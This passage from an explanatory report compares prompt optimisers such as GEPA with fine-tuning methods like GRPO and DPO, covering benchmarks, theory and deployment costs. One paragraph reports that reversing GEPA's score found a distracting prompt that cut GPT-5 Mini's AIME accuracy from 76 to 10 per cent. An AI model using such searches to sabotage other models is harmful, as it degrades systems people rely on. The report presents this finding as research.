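The corrections helped when the prompt needed information that can't be expressed as a number, such as what each code stands for. They didn't help on the ordering task. On SciERC, one correction per example produced most of the gain. On most tasks, giving the optimiser model lists of five corrections worked nearly as well as showing it the entire correct answer, so the model seems to benefit mainly from knowing where the errors are.

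The choice of examples matters too. GEPA draws its batches at random, so they mix successes and failures, although DSPy's version by default skips a batch if the parent prompt already gets every example right. In Zhou and Cheng's experiments, the average gain was 3.6 points with random batches and 8.0 points with batches containing only failures. Most of the 8.0-point gain came from one set of maths problems, where accuracy rose from 34.0 to 67.7 per cent. On the other four datasets, failure-only batches produced an average gain of about 1.5 points, and accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell. Zhou and Cheng ran each version once per dataset, so the ranking could easily change with more runs.

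In another version, the optimiser model saw no examples, only the current prompt and a description of the task. By average rank, this version's new prompts improved on their parent prompts more readily than those of any other version. Yet its final prompts gained only 1.4 points on the test sets. A parent prompt often scores some way below the best candidate in the pool, so beating it may not advance the search.

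### Choosing which prompt to revise

Suppose the pool contains three candidates, and the validation set has three tasks.

| Candidate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

GEPA first finds the highest-scoring candidates on each task. A and C tie on task 1, B leads on task 2, and A leads on task 3. GEPA then drops every dominated candidate, meaning any candidate that another one matches or beats on every task and beats on at least one. A dominates C because they tie on tasks 1 and 2 and A scores higher on task 3. No candidate dominates B because only B solves task 2.

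That leaves A, which leads on two tasks, and B, which leads on one. GEPA picks a parent at random in proportion to these counts, so it picks A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. C can't become a parent in this round, but dropped candidates stay in the pool (*AdaGEPA*, 2026).

An optimiser that always revised the candidate with the best average would revise A every time. B's prompt must contain something that solves task 2, and the optimiser would have to find it again by revising A. Keeping the two candidates with the best averages might still drop B, because B and C have the same average. The optimiser could also get stuck on one candidate. Agrawal and colleagues show a run of this kind in which the first rewrite helped, but the search used the rest of its budget on failed attempts to improve that rewrite.

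When scores can be fractions, GEPA's rule can prevent the candidate with the best average from being a parent. A fourth candidate that scored 0.9 on all three tasks would have the best average by far, but on each task either A or B would score higher, so it could never be a parent while A and B remained in the pool. GEPA would still return it at the end, since the final choice depends on the average.

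Agrawal and colleagues compared three selection rules on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, leaving the rest of the search unchanged. The unoptimised systems averaged 48.84. GEPA's rule raised this average by 12.44 points, compared with 6.05 for always revising the best candidate and 5.11 for beam search, which kept the four best candidates. On IFBench, always revising the best candidate lowered the score from 36.90 to 30.44. GEPA's rule beat this greedy rule by four points on HotpotQA, which could be chance because the test had only 300 questions. It won by six to nine points on each of the other three benchmarks, so a real advantage is likely.

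### What the optimised prompts contain

The seed prompt for the HotpotQA query writer lists only the input and output fields. Nothing in it indicates that the system has already searched once, using the user's question as typed. A model given this prompt may reasonably write a query that repeats the question, which will tend to return the same articles.

GEPA's version of the prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini, a small commercial model from 2025, explains the module's place in the system. It instructs the model to write a query that will find documents "not found in first hop" and not to paraphrase the question. It adds that the first search usually covers one of the things the question involves, and that the missing article is often about something broader or connected. For example, if the summary describes a song and the question is about the album, the model should search for the album. Much of this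 is information about the system that the developer could have written down at the start, but GEPA recovered it from patterns in the failures.

GEPA's prompts for the PUPA benchmark accumulated such lessons over successive versions. In PUPA, a trusted model rewrites a user's request before sending it to an outside model, and the score is higher for good answers and lower when personal details leak. The seed prompt scored 82.26. A revised prompt that explained how to replace names, dates and places with general terms scored 90.99. A later version added instructions for rarer cases, such as stating that an invented character is fictional, and scored 94.44. The next prompt Agrawal and colleagues print scored 94.67, so most of the improvement came early.

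### Results against other prompt optimisers

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA against Trace (with its OptoPrime optimiser), MIPROv2 and TextGrad on six benchmarks. They kept the budgets of rollouts roughly equal. These are the scores with GPT-4.1 Mini:

| Benchmark | Unoptimised | Trace | MIPROv2 | TextGrad | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 38.00 | 60.33 | 58.00 | 62.33 | 69.00 |
| IFBench | 47.79 | 51.19 | 49.15 | 48.64 | 52.72 |
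| HoVer | 46.33 | 46.00 | 48.33 | 47.67 | 51.67 |
| PUPA | 78.57 | 74.18 | 83.37 | 85.68 | 94.47 |
| AIME-2025 | 49.33 | 45.33 | 51.33 | 46.67 | 59.33 |
| LiveBench-Math | 58.20 | 60.74 | 61.84 | 63.84 | 64.13 |
| Average | 53.03 | 56.30 | 58.67 | 59.14 | 65.22 |

GEPA scored highest on every benchmark, and its average gain of 12.19 points was twice TextGrad's. With Qwen3 8B, it also beat MIPROv2 on all six benchmarks and had a higher average than GRPO, which changes the model's weights.

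The size of GEPA's lead is less certain than its direction. About a third of its average lead over TextGrad comes from AIME-2025, which has only 30 different problems, each attempted five times. On LiveBench-Math the two score almost the same. GEPA could also use more feedback than the other optimisers on some tasks. MIPROv2 learns only from scores, while Trace and TextGrad generally received the same feedback as GEPA but can't use feedback addressed to a single module. Module-specific feedback can't explain the AIME result, though, because the system tested there has only one module.

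HotpotQA accounts for about two-fifths of GEPA's total gain over the unoptimised systems. Its prompts control what the system searches for, so better prompts can retrieve articles it would otherwise miss. Zhou and Cheng also used HotpotQA, but gave the model a fixed set of three paragraphs for each question, and six of their nine prompt searches found nothing better than the seed prompt. Across all five of their datasets, the average gain was 4.5 points.

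### Merging two lines of descent

Each round changes only one module, so good prompts for different modules can end up in different candidates. For example, one descendant of the seed may have a better query writer and another a better answer writer. An optional step called Merge puts both improved prompts in a new candidate, without using a model to write anything.

Merge combines two candidates that share an ancestor, neither of which descends from the other. Both must be eligible as parents, neither may have a lower average score than the ancestor, and at least one module's prompt must have changed since the ancestor in one candidate but not in the other. For each such module, Merge takes the changed prompt. If both candidates changed a module in different ways, it takes the version from the candidate with the higher average score. The new candidate must pass a test on a small batch before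 full validation. Agrawal and colleagues allowed at most five merges per run.

The results differed between the two models:

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA | With Merge | Qwen3 8B, GEPA | With Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 69.00 | 65.67 | 62.33 | 64.33 |
| IFBench | 52.72 | 55.95 | 38.61 | 28.23 |
| HoVer | 51.67 | 56.67 | 52.33 | 51.67 |
| PUPA | 94.47 | 96.46 | 91.85 | 86.26 |
| Average of all six | 65.22 | 66.36 | 54.85 | 52.40 |

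The two mathematics systems each have a single module, so Merge has nothing to combine and their scores stay the same. On the other four benchmarks, Merge helped GPT-4.1 Mini on three and Qwen3 8B on only one.

Agrawal and colleagues attribute the difference to timing. Merging should work best once the search has produced two strong lines of prompts that contain different lessons. Merging too early uses up rollouts that could have gone into further rewrites. They used the same settings for both models, and think those settings suited Qwen3 8B poorly. This is plausible, but they didn't test other settings.

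Chance may also have played a part, particularly on IFBench, which accounts for most of Qwen3 8B's drop in performance. Its test set uses kinds of constraint that don't appear in the training or validation tasks, so a prompt can do well in validation and badly in the test. Qwen3 8B's IFBench score was also low without merging, when the search always revised the best candidate. DSPy's version of GEPA enables Merge by default.

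### From prompts to other kinds of text

The steps above do not require the text to be a prompt. Agrawal and colleagues had already tried GEPA on code, using GPT-4o to write low-level programs for an AMD chip. The programs initially used 4.25 per cent of the chip's vector-processing capacity on average. Letting the model look things up in technical manuals raised this to 16.33 per cent, while using GEPA without these lookups raised it to 30.52 per cent. The model did not consult the manuals while writing the programs in the GEPA test, but GEPA's feedback function could supply the manual passages that matched each compiler error.

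GEPA can also search for instructions that make a model worse if the score is reversed. In one such test, it found a prompt that mixed facts about honey and dolphins into an otherwise correct request for an answer in a fixed format. With this prompt, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76 to 10 per cent, mostly because the model printed the placeholder from the format instruction instead of its answer.

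*optimize_anything* (Agrawal, Lee and colleagues, May 2026) turns GEPA into a general tool. The user supplies a starting text, or just a description of the goal, and an evaluator that returns a score along with any error messages, measurements or images that might help. The tool can solve a single problem, solve a group of related problems together, or find a text that will work on new cases, as GEPA does with prompts.

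The largest gain came on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids. The search started with a ten-line program that called Gemini 3 Flash once per puzzle, and the same model proposed the changes. It ended with more than 300 lines of code that infer a rule, write a program to apply it, check the program on the examples and try to repair it if it fails. Accuracy on test puzzles rose from 32.5 to 89.5 per cent. The model's weights never changed, but the final program can call the model several times per puzzle, so some of the gain probably comes from the extra computation.

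In another test, the search reduced the cost of sending data between cloud providers by 40.2 per cent compared with a standard shortest-path method. It also wrote code for 31 common operations on graphics processors. Of these programs, 87 per cent ran at least as fast as the versions in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and a quarter were at least 20 per cent faster. On a geometry problem, packing 26 circles into a square to maximise the sum of their radii, it slightly beat the published result of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving code.

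Written feedback also helped when the tool worked on ten or more graphics operations together: 40 per cent of its programs were at least 10 per cent faster than PyTorch's, compared with none when it received only scores. In another test, on prompts, the search reached a validation score of 0.80 after about 100 rollouts when it received a score for each aspect of the answer, and after about 600 when it received only the total.

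Solving several problems together helps only if they have something in common. Tricks for using a graphics processor's memory carry over from one operation to another, but knowing the best arrangement of 26 circles helps little in finding the best one for 27. When Agrawal and colleagues optimised circle packings of different sizes together, the result for 26 circles got worse.

The tool also has no clear advantage over conventional methods on purely numerical problems. It was compared with Optuna, an established program for tuning numerical settings, on 56 test functions with 8,000 evaluations each. The tool did better on seven, Optuna did better on nine, and they tied on the other 40.

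## Can an optimised prompt match fine-tuning?

An optimised prompt can match or beat fine-tuning on some tasks, particularly when there are only a few hundred examples to learn from. The best-known evidence comes from Agrawal and colleagues, who compared GEPA with GRPO on the open model Qwen3 8B. They gave GRPO 24,000 rollouts on every benchmark and GEPA far fewer.

| Benchmark | Unoptimised | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
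|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored higher on five of the six benchmarks and led by almost six points on average. Nearly all of that lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. On the other four benchmarks, its lead averaged 0.65 points.

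The HotpotQA and HoVer systems both depend on good search queries, and adding one sentence to a prompt can correct every query at once. GRPO can make better queries more probable only after the model happens to write one, and it does so through many small updates. After 24,000 rollouts, it had raised the HotpotQA score by one point.

On AIME-2025, GRPO did better than GEPA instead, with 57 correct answers out of 150 against 48. Competition maths depends on long reasoning, and the developer has less missing information to supply in the prompt. *p1* (2026) also found that GEPA left scores on several reasoning benchmarks close to those of the base model. But the evidence from AIME is limited because the 150 attempts cover only 30 problems, and GEPA did raise GPT-4.1 Mini's score on the same competition by ten points.

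Agrawal and colleagues' figure of "up to 35x fewer rollouts" comes from IFBench and counts only the 678 rollouts GEPA used to find its final prompt, although the whole search used 3,593. When full budgets are compared, GEPA used about a sixth as many rollouts as GRPO on average.

### Was the comparison fair to GRPO?

GRPO trained the model with LoRA, which might have limited its performance. Agrawal and colleagues tested this by training all the weights on a simplified version of HoVer with two searches, and GEPA's lead over GRPO was similar. In supervised fine-tuning, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on the task the model was trained on. LoRA probably doesn't explain much of the gap, though one benchmark is weak evidence for ruling it out.

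The fixed budget is a bigger concern. In its 500 steps, GRPO went through the 150 HotpotQA training questions about 13 times and the 45 AIME training problems about 44 times. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent projects using GRPO often take up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts.

GRPO produced a much larger gain on HoVer in another study. Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2025), in *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs*, trained the same Qwen3 8B model on a version with four searches, using 500 training claims and 36,000 rollouts. The share of relevant passages that the system found rose from 60.6 to 71.0 per cent. A revised version of their method, with a different loss function and more tuning, reached 75.3 per cent. The GEPA experiments used this group's GRPO code, but GRPO gained only 3.3 points on HoVer in them. The two systems and their metrics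 differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but GRPO's weak result in the GEPA paper seems partly due to the set-up.

GEPA also had more information than GRPO, because its optimiser model used the evaluator's written feedback while GRPO received only scores. This is a real advantage of optimising in language, since GRPO cannot use such text, but it means the comparison measured the value of written feedback as well as the value of prompts. MIPROv2, a prompt optimiser that learns only from scores, averaged 47.84 on the same six benchmarks, about a point below GRPO. Prompt search and weight training therefore performed roughly equally when neither used written feedback.

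All of this evidence comes from one small model. Agrawal and colleagues couldn't run GRPO on GPT-4.1 Mini, the other model in the GEPA paper, because it is available only through OpenAI's interface.

### A comparison with preference training

*Explore More, Validate Less* compares prompt optimisers with another way of changing the weights, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of answers to the same question x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a worse one y⁻. It minimises

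−log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] ),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the worse one. The constant β controls how strongly training penalises drift from the starting model.

The model answered each of 122 to 150 training questions four times, and two passes of LoRA training followed. These are the average test scores over five benchmarks, which cover graduate-level questions, maths, following instructions, hard reasoning and HotpotQA:

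| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised | 19.41 | 41.38 |
| DPO | 21.01 | 39.99 |
| GEPA | 21.29 | 43.02 |
| MIPROv2 | 22.57 | 40.86 |
| The paper's own optimiser | 22.80 | 45.68 |

DPO improved on the starting model in three of the ten combinations of model and benchmark, compared with five for GEPA, six for MIPROv2 and all ten for the paper's own optimiser. Llama's average gain from DPO came entirely from HotpotQA, where DPO and GEPA both scored 41.00.

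The DPO run was very small, and the paper doesn't match its cost to that of the prompt searches. The prompt optimisers also chose their final prompts using up to 300 validation questions, while DPO kept the weights from the end of training. Hard tasks may have left DPO with little to learn from. Llama solved only 9.33 per cent of the hard reasoning questions at the start. At that rate, four attempts would produce no correct answer for at least two-thirds of the questions, so those questions would provide no pairs of right and wrong answers. The result is therefore a reason for caution about fine-tuning on 150 questions, but weak evidence about DPO with thousands.

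### Forge: using failures to make more data

If a shortage of examples limits both approaches, one remedy is to generate more. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (Yuan and Qian, 2026) introduced Forge, an optimiser that generates examples during the prompt search. The search resembles GEPA's, but a model also sorts the failures into "failure modes", general descriptions of what went wrong.

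In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated phone apps, the agent was asked to follow every classical artist with enough followers. It read only the first page of results and missed one. Later it accepted only two of ten payment requests for the same reason. Forge classed both errors as the same failure mode, incomplete paginated search.

When the validation score stops rising, Forge generates new training tasks from these failure modes. Take a HotpotQA question whose expected answer was "Michael Andrew Fox", to which the system replied "Michael J. Fox". Forge wrote four kinds of variation:

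- A positive example asks for another actor's full name, so the same correction applies.
- A negative example asks for Whoopi Goldberg's professional name, so giving the full birth name would be wrong.
- A boundary example keeps the original clues but asks for Fox's professional name, which reverses the right answer.
- A stress example adds articles about several people called Prince and asks for the full name of the musician.

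A second agent checks each new task and its answer before Forge adds it to the training set. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the unoptimised systems scored 55.66 and the prompt search alone scored 64.17. Adding tasks generated from random training examples lowered this to 62.38, so more data didn't help by itself. Basing the new tasks on failure modes raised the score to 68.24, and the four kinds of variation raised it to 72.18.

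Yuan and Qian then trained the same target model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with GRPO to see whether Forge's data would also help with this kind of training. This also allows a comparison between GRPO and three prompt optimisers, including ACE, which builds a structured playbook of advice. The FiNER-139 task is to tag figures in financial reports, and the LawBench task is to name the charges in criminal cases.

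| Benchmark | Unoptimised | MIPROv2 | ACE | GEPA | GRPO | GEPA with Forge data | GRPO with Forge data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 52 | 68 | 70 | 66 | 57 | 75 | 65 |
| FiNER-139 | 56 | 67 | 69 | 68 | 69 | 74 | 73 |
| LawBench | 34 | 38 | 54 | 50 | 43 | 55 | 51 |

Forge's data raised GRPO's scores by four to eight points and GEPA's by five to nine. On the original data, GRPO tied for the best score on FiNER-139, scored lowest on HotpotQA and scored between the prompt optimisers on LawBench.

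Yuan and Qian designed the GRPO runs to compare training sets, and the runs are poorly suited to comparing GRPO with prompt optimisation. GRPO ran for 100 steps with 6,400 sampled answers, rank-8 LoRA and one random seed, and each benchmark had 100 test tasks. On HotpotQA, GRPO trained an agent that could take up to three actions, whereas the prompt optimisers worked on a program with two fixed searches.

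The prompt optimisers also had help from a much stronger model, GPT-5.5, which wrote their prompts and could put some of its own understanding of, say, criminal charges into them. On the original data, GRPO learned only from the target model's answers and their scores. Such help is legitimate and often available in practice, but it makes the prompts look better than they would if the target model had to optimise them itself. A weak optimiser can do badly. In *Prompt-MII* (2025), GEPA with the older Qwen2.5 7B scored at most 0.347 out of 1 on a set of classification tasks, against 0.405 to 0.432 for a model trained specially to write instructions. The paper suggests that such a small model may be poor at reflecting on its own mistakes.

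### When fine-tuning wins

Fine-tuning has a much clearer lead in some experiments with large training sets. In *WHALE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3.5-2B on 17,917 maths problems. In each pass through the data, the model attempted every problem eight times and was then trained to imitate the attempts that reached the right answer. For comparison, they kept the weights fixed and searched for a better harness, meaning the prompts and the code that manages the model's tools, inputs and stopping rules.

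They tested both versions on 60 AIME problems, with eight attempts at each. The trained model got 74 of the 480 answers right (15.42 per cent), while the best harness got two (0.42 per cent). The harness search could change more than the prompts, so an ordinary prompt optimiser would have had fewer things to change.

The untrained model's main fault was that it ran too long, reaching the limit of 8,192 tokens before finishing in 95.83 per cent of attempts. Training it to imitate correct attempts, which had to finish within the limit, made its responses shorter and cut the share of unfinished attempts to 30.83 per cent. The harness search tried response caps, limits on the number of turns and a final request for an answer, but none of these solved the problem.

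The harness search used 256 problems and 46,080 rollouts, far fewer than the 860,000 or so rollouts that the full six passes of training would take. Kim and colleagues also report each method's best score at any point on the test set, which slightly inflates all the scores. Neither the unequal budgets nor the choice of best scores is likely to explain a gap of 74 answers to two, especially as the search had barely changed how often the model produced a readable answer.

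Training also had a substantial lead on chess puzzles, with 16,384 training puzzles and a model twice the size. On question answering with a search tool, however, the harness search matched the best trained model with less than 6 per cent as many rollouts, even though training had 18,946 questions available. A large training set therefore helps fine-tuning, but it doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning will beat harness search if the problem is in what the model receives.

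Fine-tuning also does not always need much data. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) reports that fine-tuning small models on five labelled examples beat putting the same examples in the prompt by more than 30 percentage points. The study used unoptimised prompts, and some of the models had little ability to learn from examples in a prompt, so this is mostly evidence about weak models.

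Fine-tuning can also damage abilities that the training data doesn't exercise. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* followed Qwen3-8B as it trained on a support task. The model's score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 0.73 after two passes through the data to 0.34 after eight. LoRA caused the same kind of decline. Training on new examples instead of repeating old ones gave better predictions on held-out data in every comparison, which is one reason large datasets suit fine-tuning. An optimised prompt may also hurt performance on other tasks, but the developer can remove it to restore the model's original behaviour.

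### What a prompt can change inside the model

These results raise the question of whether some tasks are beyond any prompt. A theoretical answer starts from attention, the operation by which a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) combines information from different tokens. At token i, an attention layer gives every available token j a weight Aᵢⱼ. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the layer's output is the weighted sum

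tᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ,

where vⱼ is a vector computed from token j. Now put one prompt token p in front of the text, and suppose it takes a share αᵢ of the attention. The weights must still add up to 1, so all the others shrink by the same factor, and the output becomes

tᵢ′ = αᵢ vₚ + (1 − αᵢ) tᵢ.

If the layer had given three words of a question attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the prompt takes half the attention, those weights fall to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, so the first word still counts twice as much as the second. In this layer, the prompt can add something to the output and dilute the rest, but it can't change the relative attention among the question's words. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the parameters that produce Aᵢⱼ.

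Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) proved this in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* Their result covers prefix-tuning, which inserts trained vectors at every layer and is therefore more flexible than a prompt made of words. They also trained a small transformer to sort numbers in ascending order. Fine-tuning could then teach it to sort them in descending order, but prefix-tuning couldn't. When the original training had included several tasks, a prefix could select the right one.

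The proof applies exactly to a single layer whose other inputs stay the same. In a deep network, the prompt changes one layer's output, which feeds into the next, so later layers can attend to the question differently. A large model has many layers and has learned a huge range of tasks. Petrov, Torr and Bibi conclude that prompting can bring out skills a model already has, but may fail on a new task that needs new patterns of attention. A developer can't use their theorem to determine whether a particular task needs such patterns. If the model lacks facts, a prompt can often state them.

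### Prompts as evidence about the task

Genewein and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They treat a model trained on many tasks as a Bayesian predictor. It starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over its training tasks, and uses the text so far to infer the current task. A prompt acts as evidence about the task, so prompting well means choosing evidence that leads to the right predictions.

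Coin flips show where this fails. Suppose a network has learned from coins whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, all equally likely. After h heads and t tails, an ideal predictor gives the next flip a probability of heads of

(h + 1) / (h + t + 2).

If the new task is to predict flips of a coin that lands heads 20 per cent of the time, a long prompt with one head for every four tails works well. Now suppose that each new coin is one of two types, with either a 20 or an 80 per cent chance of heads. After one head, the correct probability of another head is 68 per cent. After ten heads in a row, the coin is almost certainly the type that favours heads, and the correct probability is 80 per cent.

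With no prompt, the network's prediction after ten heads is 11/12, or 92 per cent, which is too high. A prompt of two heads and two tails lowers this to 13/16, or 81 per cent. But the same prompt makes its prediction after a single head 4/7, or 57 per cent, when it should be 68 per cent. The more flips the prompt contains, the less each new flip changes the network's predictions. Changing the weights can build in the fact that only two types of coin exist, which no sequence of flips can convey.

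This argument assumes that the network behaves like an ideal Bayesian predictor and that the prompt consists of ordinary tokens. Genewein and colleagues found that trained vectors could steer networks in ways that no sequence of tokens could, sometimes even when the network was untrained. A language model's training data is also much richer than a collection of coins and includes written descriptions of tasks, so a sentence such as "each coin is one of two types" might be enough for such a model.

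### Why a universal model exists but may not be yours

A third theoretical result seems to suggest the opposite. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* that prompting is Turing complete, meaning it can in principle carry out any computation that a computer program can. They constructed a single transformer of fixed size that can compute any computable function when given the right prompt.

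Qiu and colleagues set the transformer's weights by hand so that it works like an interpreter, executing its prompt as a program and writing out the intermediate steps. The proof allows as many steps as the computation needs, and lets the precision of the model's arithmetic grow with the length of the computation.

The theorem proves that *some* transformer can do everything with the right prompt, but it does not show that any particular trained transformer can. For example, a model whose weights are all zero gives the same output whatever the prompt, and this is compatible with the theorem. Ordinary training rewards predicting text, which does not ensure that a model can execute arbitrary programs reliably over thousands of steps. Petrov, Torr and Bibi later proved a universality result for prefixes made of vectors, which also depends on a specially built transformer.

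Even if the right prompt exists for a given model, an optimiser has to find it within a few thousand rollouts. A real model can also be far from the one in the proof. The 2-billion-weight model in the *WHALE* experiments, for example, usually ran out of tokens before it finished. The practical question is how much of a task the model can already do, which only testing can answer.

### Training the weights after improving the prompt

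A developer with access to the model's weights can use both prompt optimisation and fine-tuning. BetterTogether, a method Soylu, Potts and Khattab introduced in 2024, optimises a program's prompts and then fine-tunes the model with those prompts in place. Ziems and colleagues extended it to reinforcement learning.

Ziems and colleagues first had to adapt GRPO, which normally compares several answers to the same prompt, but in a compound system each run may send different text to the second or third module. They run the whole program several times on the same task and group the calls by module and call order. For example, all second calls to the query writer form one group. Each call receives the score of the run it belonged to, and GRPO computes the advantages within the group as usual. If one run made fewer calls than another, the method repeats an existing call to fill the gap.

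The experiments covered three programs, each with two models. Banking77 involves sorting customers' messages to a bank into 77 categories. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Task and model | Unoptimised | MIPROv2 | GRPO | MIPROv2, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.4 | 59.4 | 63.7 | 63.7 |
| Banking77, Qwen3 8B | 64.6 | 65.9 | 64.9 | 69.1 |
| PUPA, Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 86.5 |
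| PUPA, Qwen3 8B | 78.3 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| HoVer, Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5 | 63.4 | 60.2 | 68.3 |
| HoVer, Qwen3 8B | 60.6 | 69.3 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Average | 66.3 | 70.0 | 71.2 | 73.4 |

On average, each method alone gained about four or five points, and the combination gained seven. The combination came first or tied for first in five of the six rows. The exception is PUPA with Qwen3 8B, where scores varied by several points between runs.

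GRPO alone raised Llama's score on HoVer by 0.7 points, but after MIPROv2 had improved the prompts, GRPO raised it by another 4.9. GRPO can only reinforce good behaviour that the model sometimes produces. On a task scored as right or wrong, a model that succeeds 2 per cent of the time has a 22 per cent chance of at least one success in a group of 12 attempts. If a better prompt raises its success rate to 10 per cent, that chance rises to 72 per cent, so far more groups contain a success for GRPO to reinforce.

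Ziems and colleagues also looked at what training changed in HoVer cases where GRPO had done best. For a claim about a web series, the unoptimised system searched with a full question and found none of the three relevant articles. MIPROv2's version used a short phrase and found two. The trained model listed both actors, the character and the series as keywords, and found all three. In other cases, the trained model wrote that the search results hadn't yet confirmed a fact, where the other versions had recorded the fact as true. One sentence in a prompt could specify either habit. So for tasks like this one, training may have an advantage partly because it finds useful habits that the prompt search happened to miss.

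### Does the order matter?

Ziems and colleagues always optimised the prompts first. *ClusterFewshot* (2026) also tests other orders, with Qwen2.5-7B as the target model and MIPROv2 as one of the prompt optimisers. On the GSM8K maths problems, training the weights and then optimising the prompts averaged 83.06 per cent over three runs. The reverse order averaged 79.56 per cent, and optimising the prompts both before and after training the weights averaged 77.62 per cent.

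The scores behind these averages varied widely between runs. The three-stage version scored 85.28, 65.55 and 82.02, so its best run beat every run of the weights-first version. On HotpotQA, the averages for the three orders were within 1.3 points. These results show at most that the weights-first version was steadier on GSM8K. A developer who runs any of these methods only once could easily misjudge which is best.

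Later methods are designed to avoid choosing an order. *Prompt and Parameter Co-Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) uses neural networks to generate both the prompt and the model's new parameters. The two networks share some of their weights, on the theory that a good prompt and good parameters reflect shared knowledge about the task.

WHALE takes a simpler approach, alternating short spells of training with short harness searches. In maths it scored 24.79 per cent, compared with 15.42 for training alone and 0.42 for harness search alone. Kim and colleagues also tried one long phase of training followed by one long search. This scored 15.63 per cent, which is one more correct answer out of 480 than training alone. They think the long training fitted the model too closely to the original harness, and the search then overfitted to its 256 problems.

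The search was much more effective after a little training. In the first cycle of WHALE, a search with 4,608 rollouts followed a short period of training and raised the share of maths attempts with a readable final answer from 0.83 to 4.38 per cent. Without training, a search with ten times as many rollouts had raised it from zero to 0.63 per cent.

In question answering, harness search and training improved different steps. Searching for a better harness raised the share of attempts that found a document containing the answer from 26.88 to 60.61 per cent, partly by changing how many documents were retrieved. Training raised this share only modestly. But once the model had such a document, the trained version answered correctly up to 79.93 per cent of the time, compared with 57.28 per cent for the version with a better harness.

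Kim and colleagues also tested a version that alternated training with changes to the prompts alone, modelled on an earlier method called Fast-Slow Training. It beat both training alone and harness search alone in maths and chess, so prompts became useful there once the weights had begun to change. It did worse than either in question answering. The full method beat this alternating version by 4.15 to 13.00 points across the three tasks because it could rewrite the code around the model as well as its instructions.

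## What does prompt optimisation cost, and how easily can the result be deployed?

A developer pays for prompt optimisation once, for the search, and then pays a little more on every call, because the optimised prompt is usually much longer than the seed. The total is

F + N · k · p,

where F is the cost of the search, N is the number of calls to the finished system, k is the number of extra tokens per call and p is the price of one input token.

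The extra tokens in an optimised prompt soon cost more than the search that produced it. In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) ran GEPA on six benchmarks with GPT-4.1 Mini and spent an average of $11.34 on each, including the final test. The resulting prompts totalled about 1,500 tokens on average, counting all of a system's modules. Dumitrescu and colleagues give the model's list price in October 2026 as $0.40 per million input tokens, so 1,500 tokens cost $0.0006. At that price, the prompt tokens have cost more than $11.34 after about 19,000 calls.

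### A million calls

OpenAI's mid-range model GPT-6.1 Sol cost $2 per million input tokens in late October 2026, according to *OpenAI API Pricing (2026)*, a guide from the AI vendor Morph. At that price, adding 1,500 input tokens to each of a million calls would cost $3,000.

Prompt caching removes most of this cost. The provider stores its processing of the start of a prompt and reuses it for later requests that begin with the same text. Cached input to GPT-6.1 Sol costs 95 per cent less, which reduces the $3,000 to $150. Storing the text for 30 minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input rate, or about $5 for a month of continuous storage. A million calls a month is one every 2.6 seconds, so almost every call would use the cache. A developer making one call an hour would pay more with 30-minute storage than without caching, because the stored text would expire between calls.

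A fine-tuned model may need only a short prompt, but somebody has to train and run it. Chen's figures imply that renting an A100, a GPU common in AI work, costs about $1.50 an hour. In Agrawal and colleagues' GRPO experiments, one GPU did the training while others generated the answers. The table assumes that training takes two A100s for a day and that one A100 can then handle all the traffic.

| Option | One-time cost | Cost over a month with a million calls |
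|---|---|---|
| Longer prompt, no caching | roughly $60 to $70 | $3,000 |
| Longer prompt, with caching | roughly $60 to $70 | about $155 |
| Custom model on one rented GPU | $72 | $1,080 |

The one-time cost of the prompt assumes that GEPA would use as many tokens with GPT-6.1 Sol as it did with GPT-4.1 Mini. The monthly costs aren't directly comparable because the $155 comes on top of the normal bill for GPT-6.1 Sol, while the $1,080 is the whole cost of running a small open model, which may do the task less well. A company that already runs an open model on its own GPUs would pay almost nothing extra to add a LoRA adapter.

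Longer answers also raise the cost. GPT-6.1 Sol's output costs $10 per million tokens, so a prompt that makes each answer 300 tokens longer adds as much to the cost of each call as 1,500 uncached input tokens.

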